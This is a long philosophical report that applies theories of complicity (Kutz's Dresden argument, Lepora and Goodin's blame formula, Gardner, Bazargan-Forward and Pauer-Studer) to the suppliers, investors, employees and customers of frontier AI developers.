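# Complicity in AI risk: the responsibility of suppliers, investors, employees and customers

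## What is complicity, and who stands behind a frontier AI developer?

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else chiefly commits. Most people would say, for example, that a woman who lends a gun for a robbery bears some responsibility, even though she robs nobody herself. Philosophers and lawyers have studied complicity mainly in crimes, wars and corrupt organisations, but the same question arises about frontier AI developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers, including some who work for these companies, believe that such models could one day cause a catastrophe, and some of them think human extinction is possible. No developer could build these models without investors, employees, customers, and suppliers of chips and data centres. These people do not run the company, and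 most never think of themselves as taking part in anything dangerous.

### Principals and contributors

The vocabulary comes from criminal law. The principal is the party that commits the wrong or, in the case of AI, creates the risk, and the accomplice is a party that helps. Complicity is a way of becoming liable for a crime that another person committed, not a separate crime, as Bazargan-Forward points out in *Complicity* (2017). Because "accomplice" already implies blame, this report uses "contributor" for a party that helps the principal without committing the wrong itself. Calling a chip maker a contributor does not in itself criticise it. Complicity here means any moral responsibility that a contributor bears for the principal's wrong. A contributor that is responsible in this sense owes a justification or an excuse, and some contributors have a good one.

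In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) distinguishes helping from doing by its causal route. He argues that principals and accomplices both affect what happens, but that accomplices do so through what principals do. A factory that makes AI chips trains no model, and any effect it has on anyone's safety comes through the developer's decisions.

Bazargan-Forward doubts that most cases of complicity need a special category. He compares asking a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, to building a machine that has the same chance of killing the enemy. If the enemy dies, he thinks the guilt in both cases comes from culpably acting in a way that caused a death, and that the friend's free choice makes no difference. Other philosophers deny that anyone can be responsible for another's conduct, including H. D. Lewis, whom Boult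 (2024) quotes in *Epistemic Complicity*. This disagreement matters less for suppliers and investors than it seems to, because even on Lewis's view people are responsible for their own acts. Someone who gives a robber a gun is responsible for handing it over, though Lewis would not hold her responsible for the robbery as well.

### What complicity is not

People who carry out a wrong together are all principals. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017) treats literal cooperation in a wrong as more than complicity, because each cooperator bears full responsibility for the outcome. In a bank robbery, the lookout and the driver are as responsible as the gunman. In technology, the line can be hard to draw. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm, and so contributes to later misuse,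 with consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime to track innocent people. The consultants are co-principals. A developer's own staff are hard to classify for the same reason. A company acts only through people, and the executives who decide to train and release a model look more like principals than helpers, while an accountant with no part in that decision does not.

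Vicarious liability requires neither a contribution nor fault from the party held liable. The usual example is an employer that must pay for an injury an employee negligently caused at work. Lord Burrows, who gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), called it an unusual form of liability because the defendant is liable for a tort (a civil wrong) committed by a third party. An accomplice's liability also depends on another's wrong, but she incurs it by her own intentional act. Usage varies, and Boult uses "vicarious responsibility" for all these kinds of responsibility, including complicity. In the strict legal sense, vicarious liability usually makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, so it doesn't help determine whether an engineer is responsible for her laboratory's wrongs.

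Lepora and Goodin set aside involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that lies wholly in the past. Mere association has no causal effect either. Someone who plays tennis with a laboratory's chief executive, or rents the office next door, adds nothing to the models. Association can become contribution when the wrongdoer relies on it. For example, criminals who know that a certain witness never reports them may commit another crime for that reason. A respected scientist's friendly silence about a laboratory could also contribute if it made recruitment easier. Not every theory of complicity requires a causal contribution. *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (Kutz 2000), a chapter of the most influential modern book on complicity, focuses instead on participatory intention, which is an individual's intention to do her part in something a group does together.

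### Implicated, to blame, and what to do next

An accusation of complicity usually combines three questions that can have quite different answers: whether a person is implicated at all, how blameworthy she is, and what she should now do. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, and Lepora and Goodin count her as complicit, but she deserves no blame. But Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice must perform a contributing action and that doing so is always blameworthy. On this view, being implicated and being to blame are inseparable, which makes the teller a hard case. Presumably he would reply that a coerced teller is not an accomplice, in which case much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "accomplice".

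The difference between what people can be blamed for and what they should do matters more in practice. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, discuss humanitarian organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by the men who had carried out the genocide. Their aid could strengthen the killers, but leaving meant abandoning the refugees. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. By the same reasoning, an engineer who stays at an AI laboratory to make its models safer might be implicated and still be right to stay. Good intentions alone do not make her right, because that depends on what her staying achieves.

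Boult draws a related distinction between backward-looking responsibility, for something one has done, and forward-looking responsibility, for something one owes. A supplier that learned of a danger only yesterday may deserve no blame for its past sales, but it now has to decide whether to keep selling. An engineer who resigned last year may deserve some blame for earlier work, even with little left to withhold. Persson and Hedlund (2022) raise the forward-looking question when they ask how far citizens and consumers have a moral responsibility to consider the effect of their choices on the long-term development of AI. One could believe they have this responsibility without blaming anybody. How much blame a given contribution deserves is a separate question that depends on closeness to the wrong, knowledge and several other factors.

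### The chain behind a frontier model

For practical purposes the chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, according to IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026). Its revenue reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, chiefly because of demand for equipment to make AI chips. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that buyers are already eager to place orders for 2030. ASML can withhold new machines, and presumably also maintenance and upgrades, which brought in €3.3 billion in the same quarter. Export rules already bar the most advanced machines from China, though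 governments made that decision. ASML is also several steps removed from any AI laboratory, because it sells to chip factories, which use the same machines to print chips for phones and laptops.

Companies such as Nvidia design accelerators, the processors that do the many parallel calculations needed to train AI models, and supply the software that makes them usable. Nvidia sends its designs to a manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, and sells the finished chips. It can therefore refuse a customer, decide how many accelerators each buyer gets in a shortage, or stop supporting the software. The manufacturer has less control over who gets the chips. It can decline to make a chip or ration its factory space, but its contract is with the designer, and it may not know which laboratory will receive which chip.

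Cloud companies put the accelerators into data centres and rent out the computing power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who takes part in AI supply chains, describes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as infrastructure providers on which nearly all uses of AI depend. Unlike a chip maker, which has parted with its product once the sale is complete, a cloud company can still stop supplying a developer, because it provides its service continuously, both while the model trains and while customers use it.

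Laboratories must pay to train a model long before it earns any money, so they sell shares to venture funds, cloud companies and chip makers. An investor can refuse to join the next round of funding, and can use any votes or board seat that come with its shares. Someone who buys existing shares from another shareholder gives the company no money and so has less to withhold. Employees supply skill and judgement, and can withhold their labour, alone or together. They also often know things about the models that outsiders do not. Hopkins and colleagues sort the chain into six roles, which include neither investors nor employees, perhaps because the study tracks models and data rather than money and work. The roles do include data providers, such as the sites whose text is used in training. Many of the people who wrote that text never agreed to help, so it is hard to call them complicit.

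Paying customers, at the far end of the supply chain, provide revenue and can cancel. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large firms that buy AI services can have a notable influence on providers. Individuals matter mostly in aggregate and see little of what happens earlier in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that users know best what they will do with a system, but may not know about failures that someone earlier in the chain had already identified.

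"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for these relationships. Google designs accelerators, rents out computing power, trains its own frontier models and owns part of Anthropic, so it is both a principal and a contributor. No single party controls the whole. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that putting the full legal burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. That is a fair objection to blaming one party alone, but it does not absolve any party of its share of responsibility. Hopkins and colleagues are suspicious of how these chains seem to have grown by themselves, because this encourages participants to assume that they bear very little responsibility. They argue that people made the arrangements and could make different ones.

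### Five cases

Five imagined contributors, none of them extreme, cover most of this ground:

- A chip designer sells accelerators to every laboratory that can pay, the careful and the careless alike. It trains no frontier model itself.
- A cloud company rents a laboratory the data centres in which it trains its models, and owns shares in the same laboratory.
- A saver puts part of her wages into an index fund, which holds whatever a published market index contains without choosing companies. Both the chip designer and the cloud company are in the index. She has never looked.
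- An engineer at the laboratory trains its models. He likes the work and worries about where it is going.
- A subscriber pays the laboratory 20 dollars a month for a chatbot that helps with her letters.

Not all five are clearly contributors. The saver's fund buys most of its shares from other investors, so perhaps none of her money reaches the laboratory, and on a causal view she may be no more than an associate. The cloud company could be more than a contributor if it plans the training runs jointly with its tenant. The engineer plainly contributes, and so does the subscriber, though only 240 dollars a year.

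### A harm that the developer does not want

In textbook cases of complicity, the principal wants a crime to happen, the helpers know what it is, and it happens. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, an acquaintance gives a would-be robber a gun in return for a quarter of the loot. In another, hundreds of criminals send money to a villain who has announced that she is collecting it to hire an assassin. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses an example from Kutz that is closer to the AI case. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer products. Kutz holds him complicit even if he is sceptical of the company's ends. But in this case too, somebody intends to make land mines, and the mines do what their makers intend.

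Contributors to a frontier developer might share in the wrong of creating a risk, by helping to expose people to a grave danger without their agreement and without sufficient justification. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, and so has the friend who gave him the keys. On this reading, contributors could be complicit now, whether or not a catastrophe ever comes. The developer does not want one, since its managers would be among the victims, and it may well employ people to prevent one. Locating the wrong in the creation of the risk makes more sense than locating it in the catastrophe itself, because then nobody would be complicit yet, and after an extinction nobody would be left to answer for it.

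Anyone who accepts that reading must also accept that if the developer's risk-taking is justified, because the danger is tiny or the benefits are great enough, suppliers and subscribers are not complicit in any wrong. Existing theories of complicity also fit these contributors poorly. Pauer-Studer presents the common view that complicity in moral wrongdoing requires intentionally supporting the other's transgression. Taken strictly, this view implies that almost no one in the chain is complicit, since they intentionally support the making of models and not the danger. Kutz has a separate category, facilitation, for aiding a wrong without intending to promote it, and the chip designer seems to belong there if anywhere. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether a person can be derivatively liable for wrongs that she does not intend but could foresee.

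Competition between several laboratories complicates the question further. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book, Kutz discusses pollution, where many people's actions cause serious damage but the people don't act in concert, so the usual basis for complicity is missing. A race between rival developers looks more like pollution than like a conspiracy, even though each developer is itself a tightly organised group.

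Some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from the subject. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, they argue that those who hail AI as humanity's saviour and those who fear it as an existential threat both fail to address the real questions of responsibility. Biased decisions, false content and breaches of privacy, which Hopkins and colleagues list among the harms of AI supply chains, fit the older model of complicity better than catastrophe does, because they have already happened to identifiable people. A cloud company or a subscriber might be complicit in these harms whether or not AI threatens extinction, but proving that would not establish complicity in the risk of extinction.

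## Can people be accountable for a harm to which their own act made no difference?

Most contributors to a frontier developer could stop contributing without visible effect. A subscriber who cancels costs the laboratory 20 dollars a month, and an engineer who resigns leaves hundreds of colleagues at work on the same model. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, the subscriber and the engineer are accountable for very little. Kutz calls this the disappearance of individual accountability. He thinks the most serious harms of modern life come from groups in which no single member makes much difference, and that if this excuses each member, nobody is accountable for what they all do together.

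### Dresden and the Individual Difference Principle

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when its causes were more than enough to produce it. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, illustrates the problem with three attackers who stab a man to death. In one version, it takes all three wounds to kill him, so each attacker made a difference, but no single wound would have killed him. In another, each wound would have been fatal by itself, so each attacker can say the man would have died anyway. In a third, any two of the wounds would have killed him, so no single wound was necessary or sufficient. A court would convict all three attackers of murder in every version. Lawson accepts that verdict but thinks our ordinary idea of individual responsibility does not explain it.

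Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which started a firestorm. About 8,000 airmen took part. Kutz believes that the raid was inhumane and had no strategic value, and that this was almost certainly apparent at the time. Others have disputed the claim about strategic value, but his argument depends only on the raid having been wrong. He argues that there were so many aircraft that the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed away. Kutz thinks each airman could therefore truthfully tell the survivors that he had not caused their suffering, but would still be accountable.

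The Individual Difference Principle, as Kutz calls it, would excuse the airman. Its first part, on the basis of accountability, is that a person is accountable for a harm only if her act made a difference to its occurrence. Its second part, on the object of accountability, is that she is accountable only for the difference her own act made. On this principle, an airman whose bombs changed nothing is not accountable at all. If his bombs burned a few more houses, he is accountable for those houses, but nobody is accountable for the firestorm.

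In an unpublished draft, *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, Smith (2014) lists two further principles that Kutz rejects for similar reasons. Under the Control Principle, people are responsible only for harms whose occurrence they could control. Under the Autonomy Principle, they are not responsible for harm that others do, unless they induced or coerced the others to do it. Both principles would excuse the airman, because he could not have stopped the raid and did not make anyone else fly.

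These principles imply that no ordinary airman is accountable for the destruction of Dresden. Kutz is sure that every airman is, so he concludes that the principles do not hold for things people do together. His argument will not convince someone who thinks that only the commanders were accountable, because it relies on an intuition that she does not share.

He replaces the Individual Difference Principle with the Complicity Principle, which has the same two parts. The basis for holding a person accountable is now her intentional participation in the wrong others do or the harm they cause. The object is everything she and the others do together, regardless of the difference she made, so the airman is accountable for the whole raid rather than one 8,000th of it.

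### What counts as participating

Participation requires a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part. Kutz defines one's part as whatever one ought to do for the group to reach its goal. In his example of a picnic, one friend buys the cheese and the other buys the wine. Each is the exclusive author of a purchase, and both are inclusive authors of the picnic. The first friend bought the cheese for the picnic, even though buying it did not bring about the whole picnic. Pauer-Studer explains that, for Kutz, exclusive authorship depends on causing the outcome, whereas inclusive authorship depends on aiming at it.

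Kutz sets a much weaker test for joint action than most theorists. Michael Bratman holds that two people share an intention only if each knows of the other's intention and holds her own partly because of it. Kutz requires only that their goals overlap, meaning that at least one outcome would satisfy both. He worries that a stricter test would excuse people who were "just doing their job", and criminal organisations that deliberately keep their members ignorant of each other's work. A participant doesn't have to approve of the goal either, since an employee who cares only about her salary can still intend to do her part.

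This can have harsh results. Smith imagines two men who agree to paint a house together. One buys stolen paint to save money and doesn't tell the other, who would have pulled out if he had known. On her reading of Kutz, the second man is still morally tainted, because people who extend their powers by working with others take the risk of what the others will do. That seems too severe if "tainted" means blameworthy, but it is easier to accept if it means only that he should help compensate the paint's owner.

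In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) describes participation as a "threshold condition". Anyone who participates intentionally in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, but what she owes, and what others may demand of her, depends on her position and on theirs. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine applies this to Kutz's example of the airmen who bombed Dresden. He thinks that nobody should accuse them of homicide, but that they have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm, which calls for regret, memory, confession and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. In his view, an airman who said he didn't care, because he had no effect on the number of dead, would be morally defective.

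Lawson describes how Kutz also distinguishes between positions inside an organisation, comparing an engineer whose control modules go into land mines with two colleagues, a vice-president in charge of sales and a shipping clerk. The vice-president cannot do her job without identifying with the sale and use of the mines, which places her at the core of the company's activity. The engineer and the clerk merely participate, so they are at the periphery. Tracy Isaacs objects that everyone with a participatory intention passes the same test, so the Complicity Principle gives no way to rank them. Core and periphery are only metaphors, and Kutz still needs a way to measure how far a person is from the core.

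### The five cases

The engineer who trains models has a participatory intention if anyone in the chain does. His code has to work with his colleagues' code, and most of his daily work makes sense only as part of building a model. He might say that he just writes training code. Kutz considers a similar defence from Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who says that she only works in the lab. The Defense Department gives her university laboratory money for a technology with likely military uses. According to Pauer-Studer, Kutz answers that Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she has already accepted that she is implicated.

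However, the Defense Department wants weapons, whereas no AI developer wants a catastrophe. Whether this difference excuses the engineer depends on what the group is supposed to have done wrong. Suppose the crew of a liner agree to cross a fog bank at full speed to arrive on time. Nobody intends a collision, but the stoker intends to do his part in sailing at full speed, and if sailing at full speed through fog is wrong, he is intentionally taking part in something wrong. By the same reasoning, if training and releasing the model exposes people to an unjustified risk, the engineer takes part in that wrong even though he never intends the risk. Kutz's land-mine engineer is in much the same position. He intends to do his part in producing whatever the company sells and need not intend the sale of mines, but Kutz still holds him accountable, though less so than the vice-president.

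If the wrong is the catastrophe itself, it would be an accident. In a passage Smith quotes, Kutz discusses what stockholders owe when a company has an accident and cannot pay for the damage. He says that they did nothing wrong by buying stock, but that their participation makes them accountable for repair. So he thinks members of a group can owe something for a harm that was not the group's goal. It would be odd if an engineer owed less than a stockholder. Repair might be possible after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, but not after an extinction.

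The engineer also participates only in his own laboratory's work. He intends to help build its model, not to take part in a race among laboratories, and he is not working with the engineers at rival companies. If the danger comes mainly from the race, Kutz's principle makes him accountable for his laboratory's conduct in it, but not for the race as a whole.

The chip designer's position is different, and is like that of a grocer who sells cheese to the two friends. The grocer is not an author of their picnic, because he intends to sell cheese, and his sale would be complete even if they took it home and threw it away. The chip designer likewise intends to sell accelerators, and would be paid even if a laboratory left them in their crates. The goal it shares with each buyer is the sale.

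The designer is therefore a facilitator, who helps without intending the wrong. Kutz puts facilitation in the same chapter as pollution, not among the harms that people do jointly and intentionally. But he discusses facilitators under the heading "Complicity without participation", so he evidently thinks they can be complicit on some other basis. The Dresden argument does not supply that basis, because the designer cannot be compared to an airman, so anyone who wants to hold a chip designer accountable needs a separate argument.

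The cloud company's case falls between those of the engineer and the designer. Renting out a data centre is an ordinary sale, but if the company and the laboratory planned the training runs together, they would share a goal of the kind Kutz describes. The subscriber pays 20 dollars for help with her letters and does not think of the payment as her part in any joint project.

Kutz would probably count the saver as a participant in the companies she partly owns. He holds that all stockholders participate intentionally, including those who invest through a manager, and that they should pay for repair in proportion to their shares. Smith argues that Kutz is misapplying his own theory. Someone who buys an index fund cannot exclude any company in it, and people in workplace pension schemes often cannot choose the manager or find out what the scheme holds. Smith concedes that the index buyer acts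 voluntarily, since she could stay out of the index. But participation also requires her to think of herself as doing her part in the company's project, and a saver who has never looked at the list of companies can't think of herself that way. Smith concludes that such people participate in the stock market rather than in particular companies, so they are accountable for the gains they receive from wrongdoing but not for the wrongdoing itself. Smith's argument is stronger on Kutz's own definition of participation.

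### Can accountability do without causation?

Some philosophers reject Kutz's step from "no airman made a difference" to "no airman caused the suffering". Two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, each fatally, both seem to have killed him, although he would still have died if only one had fired. One way to explain this is to deny that a cause must make a difference to whether its effect happens. Michael Moore, whose work Bazargan-Forward cites, defends a theory of causation meant to handle such cases. The other way is to describe the effect more precisely. Dresden would have burned without any particular crew, but not in exactly the same way or at exactly the same time.

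The finer description seems to let in too many causes. If a pilot carried a letter from his mother, the raid would have differed slightly had she not posted it, but nobody thinks she helped to burn Dresden. Defenders of the finer description answer that affecting an event's details is necessary for being a cause of it but not sufficient. Kutz's better objection is that metaphysical differences are not always moral ones. It would be absurd to hold one pilot responsible for the whole event because it would have gone slightly differently without him. But a defender of causation can agree, and say that causal involvement determines only whether a person is answerable at all, while intention, knowledge and role determine how much blame they deserve.

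Dresden is not a very good example of making no difference. Levine puts the number of dead at 35,000, which is higher than most historians now accept, but even at 25,000 an equal share would be about three deaths for each airman. That share is a small fraction of the atrocity, but it is not "imperceptible" and can still be a terrible thing to have done.

The engineer's code is in the model and the chip designer's chips trained it, so both are causally involved, whether or not the laboratory could have managed without them. Whether it matters that someone else would have stepped in is a separate question. Kutz and his critics would really disagree about a different engineer, one who spends a year on a component that the laboratory scraps before release. He meant to do his part, but none of his work is in the finished model. On Kutz's principle, he is as accountable as his colleagues for any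 harm the model does.

Critics of this result say that an intention alone gives no reason to share responsibility for what others did. An intention without effects looks like a private wish, which an outsider who cheers the laboratory on may share. Perhaps one could blame the engineer for trying, but not for the outcome. Kutz replies, in a passage Pauer-Studer quotes, that participants' wills show in one another's acts because those acts represent a project that each has taken as her own. So the engineer differs from the outsider because he acted on a plan he shared with his colleagues.

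The reply is most plausible for small groups with a definite plan. A lookout who sees nobody coming is plainly one of the robbers, even though he may seem to have had no effect on the robbery. But if the others went in only because he was keeping watch, he did have an effect. It is surprisingly hard to describe someone who is clearly implicated and clearly had no effect. This difficulty counts against Kutz but doesn't refute him, because his principle may still explain why the lookout is accountable for the whole robbery and not just for keeping watch.

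A theory based only on participation also explains little about responsibility when people cause harm without a shared plan. Off Newfoundland, fishing crews took so much cod that the stock collapsed. The crews had no common project, and one boat fewer would not have saved the fish. If the crews share responsibility, it must be because they took the cod.

### Knowledge instead of intention

Lawson tries to close this gap by amending Kutz's principle, replacing intentional participation with knowing contribution. Under the amended principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome that results from their combined contributions. She is still accountable for the whole harm, as she would be under Kutz's principle. Lawson's example is motorists who contribute to climate change. Kutz excludes them because no motorist drives in order to warm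 the planet, but Lawson argues that accountability depends on how a person ought to understand her own conduct, not how she does understand it. On his view, a motorist who knows that emissions add up is accountable even if she thinks only about her own journey.

This amendment would make the chip designer, the cloud company and the subscriber accountable if they know what they are contributing to. It would not cover the saver who has never looked into what their money funds, because Lawson requires actual knowledge. He sees some merit in including people who ought to know, but does not do so because it is unclear how far people must educate themselves about the remote effects of what they do.

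Critics can fairly object that Lawson's account holds nearly everybody accountable. He answers that accountability comes in degrees, and that how accountable a person is depends on how far her role forces her to treat the harmful outcome as if it were worth pursuing for its own sake. The land-mine company's vice-president must choose her actions by whether they sell mines, and monitor her success, while the clerk only has to get packages to their destination in good order. Lawson says that the same measure works where the outcome is foreseen but is nobody's goal. It is difficult to see how, since no motorist treats a warmer climate as worth pursuing, and no engineer, however senior, treats a catastrophe that way, so all of them would have almost no accountability.

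His example also has a weakness. He says one car's emissions do no harm at all because nearby plants would easily absorb them. But plants do not absorb one driver's carbon separately from everyone else's, and it is at least as natural to say that each driver adds a very small amount to the total. If so, motorists do make a difference, and the example does not show that people can be accountable without making one.

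### Authorising others to act

Bazargan-Forward agrees with Kutz that people can be liable for harms they did not cause, but he bases the liability on a relationship between two parties rather than on an intention. If one person agrees to act at another's request, the one who asked can be liable for what the other foreseeably does in pursuit of the agreed goal. In his Assassination Fund case, hundreds of criminals send a villain far more money than she needs to hire a hitman. A particular donation might never be spent, but Bazargan-Forward still holds its donor liable for the murder. He reasons that the villain in effect promised to hire a killer if enough money came in, the donors accepted that promise by paying, and she then acted on their behalf.

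Bazargan-Forward tests the idea on a smaller case. A disabled woman asks a friend to clean her front yard, and the friend agrees. Later the friend drives past the house without realising whose it is, cannot bear the sight of the yard, cleans it, and recklessly damages a neighbour's prized orchids. Bazargan-Forward thinks the disabled woman owes something for the orchids, although her request played no part in what happened. This case shows most clearly how his theory differs from a causal one, but it seems at least as reasonable to say that the friend was acting on her own behalf.

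He treats authorisation as a matter of degree. It is stronger when both parties see one as acting for the other, when more is at stake, and when the agreement is firmer, for example when it is in writing. Stronger authorisation makes the authorising party liable to a greater degree and for a wider range of acts.

Among contributors to AI, his theory best fits a venture fund that invests in a laboratory so that the laboratory can train its next model. The contract is formal, the stakes are high, and the fund would have a complaint if the laboratory spent the money on something else. The fund could not excuse itself by showing that other investors had offered more than enough money. The theory fits a chip designer less well, because the designer does not ask the laboratory to do anything on its behalf. It also fits a subscriber less well, because the laboratory promises the subscriber only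 a chatbot.

The theory doesn't fit the engineer's case well, because his employer authorised him to act and not the other way round. The simplest version of the theory therefore makes the company liable for the engineer's acts. But Bazargan-Forward also thinks that people who cooperate intentionally can become liable for one another's acts. Applying this to a laboratory would require showing that its staff act at one another's behest, which is more plausible for a small team of founders than for a company of several thousand.

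### Professional roles

Pauer-Studer offers a different account for employees because she thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology. He says Miriam cannot sustain the belief that she only works in the lab, but some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they could sustain it for a whole career. Pauer-Studer therefore asks whether a person's description of her job is coherent given the institution she works in, not whether she can believe it.

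Her argument starts from the rules that make up a practice. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and still be a basketball player. Professions also have a defining aim, which for judges is justice. If someone claims a professional identity but works for an institution that makes its defining aim impossible, their claim is incoherent, and they cannot use it to show that they are not complicit.

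Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts of Nazi Germany. From 1943 Morgen investigated embezzlement and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He did not intend the extermination of the Jews, and was deeply shocked to discover it. Pauer-Studer therefore thinks that participatory intentions are a poor guide to his complicity. Morgen saw himself as a judge upholding the law, but Himmler had supreme authority over his court. Himmler had ordered the worst of the crimes, and allowed the prosecutions to deter corruption. Justice was not possible in such a court, so Morgen could not have been the judge he claimed to be.

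Pauer-Studer does not hold that everybody who works for a wrongdoing organisation is complicit, because some people stay in order to subvert it. The details of the institution therefore matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer says his job is to make a laboratory's models safe. If the laboratory has delayed releases because of what its safety staff found, his description is coherent. If it would release the model whatever they found, then on her account he can't cite his job title in his defence, however sincere he is. The argument concerns only whether the institution leaves room for the aim he claims to serve, so the laboratory doesn't have to resemble the SS for it to apply.

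Her account works less well against people who don't claim to be doing good. An engineer who says he trains models for the money, and has never pretended that his work makes anyone safer, describes himself coherently. Yet he is surely no less complicit than a colleague who sincerely believes he is helping. Kutz's principle applies to both, because both intend to do their part in building the model.

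## How is the degree of someone's complicity judged?

Under Kutz's test, everyone who intends to do her part is complicit, so the test does not show who is more to blame. Other philosophers base complicity on contribution instead of intention. They hold that a person who knowingly helps someone else do wrong is complicit even if she does not share the wrongdoer's intention, and that sharing it makes her complicity worse. With this approach, one can at least try to measure how much each contributor helped.

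### Acting through someone else

Gardner ties complicity closely to causation. He argues that a man who pays a hitman causes a death but that only the hitman is a killer, because killing means causing a death other than through another person's killing. On this view, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler without food has killed the child, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child has only contributed to a killing. Gardner thinks morality distinguishes killing from contributing to a killing because people answer directly for their own acts, but for other people's acts only insofar as they contribute to them.

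Gardner thinks help makes someone complicit only if it affects what the wrongdoer does, but the wrongdoer need not have depended on it. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the burglar breaks in with them, even if he could have got in some other way. If the burglar leaves the tools in his van, the lender has only tried to help. Gardner would therefore disagree with Kutz about the engineer whose component the laboratory scraps before release. On Gardner's view, the engineer's year of work was a failed attempt to help, unless it helped the project in some other way.

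Gardner also discusses an arms dealer who says that if he did not sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner replies that the dealer cannot simply weigh his rivals' sales against his own, because he is responsible for his own sales in a way that he is not responsible for theirs. He could use his rivals' sales to justify his own only if he dealt in arms in order to prevent theirs, and he plainly does not. The same condition would apply to an engineer who says that someone more reckless would take his job. He cannot use that defence if the thought played no part in his decision to stay.

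Gardner thinks that even failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, because preventing wrongdoing is everybody's business. This doesn't make everyone complicit in everything, since people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. How well placed they are depends on their relationship to the wrongdoer, where they are and how much they know about what is going on. An engineer who watches a manager hide a test result would therefore bear more responsibility than a subscriber who reads about it a year later. But Gardner offers no scale for such comparisons, and he leaves open exactly what an accomplice has to know or intend.

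### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin offer a scale of complicity, with minimum conditions for being on it at all. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, they count a person as complicit only if her contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and she knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that she is contributing and that there is something wrong with what she contributes to. She does not have to participate in it. *On complicity and compromise* gives the example of a man who donates to a Boy Scout at his door, which contributes to the troop's project but doesn't make him part of the troop. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz overlooks this difference.

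Even if complicity requires only knowledge of the wrong, a person must still intend the act that contributes to it. Someone who writes a cheque, knowing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people with them, intends to write the cheque. Lepora and Goodin hold that she need not also intend the killing to be complicit. They argue that when one person knowingly helps to carry out another's bad intention, the two people's intentions are no longer wholly separate.

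Above the minimum, blame depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her act, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the principal's purpose. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the principal was doing wrong. If any of these three conditions is wholly missing, she is not responsible and deserves no blame.

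The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, regardless of how much the person who commits it is to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does so. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, if a laboratory's chief executive sincerely and reasonably believes that his models are safe, he may deserve little blame for releasing a dangerous one. But the risk is just as large, and a supplier who knew of the danger could be more to blame than he is.

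The book's general statement of the formula lists the four factors without fixing how they combine. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives an arithmetical version:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies everything else in the formula, so a person with none scores zero. Someone who does not share the principal's purpose can still have a positive score, because her contribution is counted separately. Under the formula, then, knowing contribution is enough for complicity, and shared purpose makes it worse.

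### What makes a contribution large

Centrality is the most mathematical component of the contribution factor. Lepora and Goodin list the possible ways in which the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate what proportion of the total requires the contribution. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory would train a dangerous model on one designer's chips alone, a 30 per cent chance that it would mix them with a rival's chips but could manage without them, and a 20 per cent chance that it would use only its own chips. The designer's chips are necessary only in the first case, so their centrality is 0.5. These percentages assume that the laboratory trains the model, so centrality doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. That likelihood has to enter the formula elsewhere, presumably through the badness of taking the risk.

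Lepora and Goodin use the same idea to explain how people can contribute to an overdetermined harm. If four members of a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, none of them made a difference, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed. They call such an act "potentially essential" and think this explains much of what is puzzling about the Dresden airmen. They judge contributions by what people could reasonably have expected beforehand, not by what happened. Unlike Gardner, they would presumably count the engineer with the scrapped component as complicit if the component looked useful while he was working on it.

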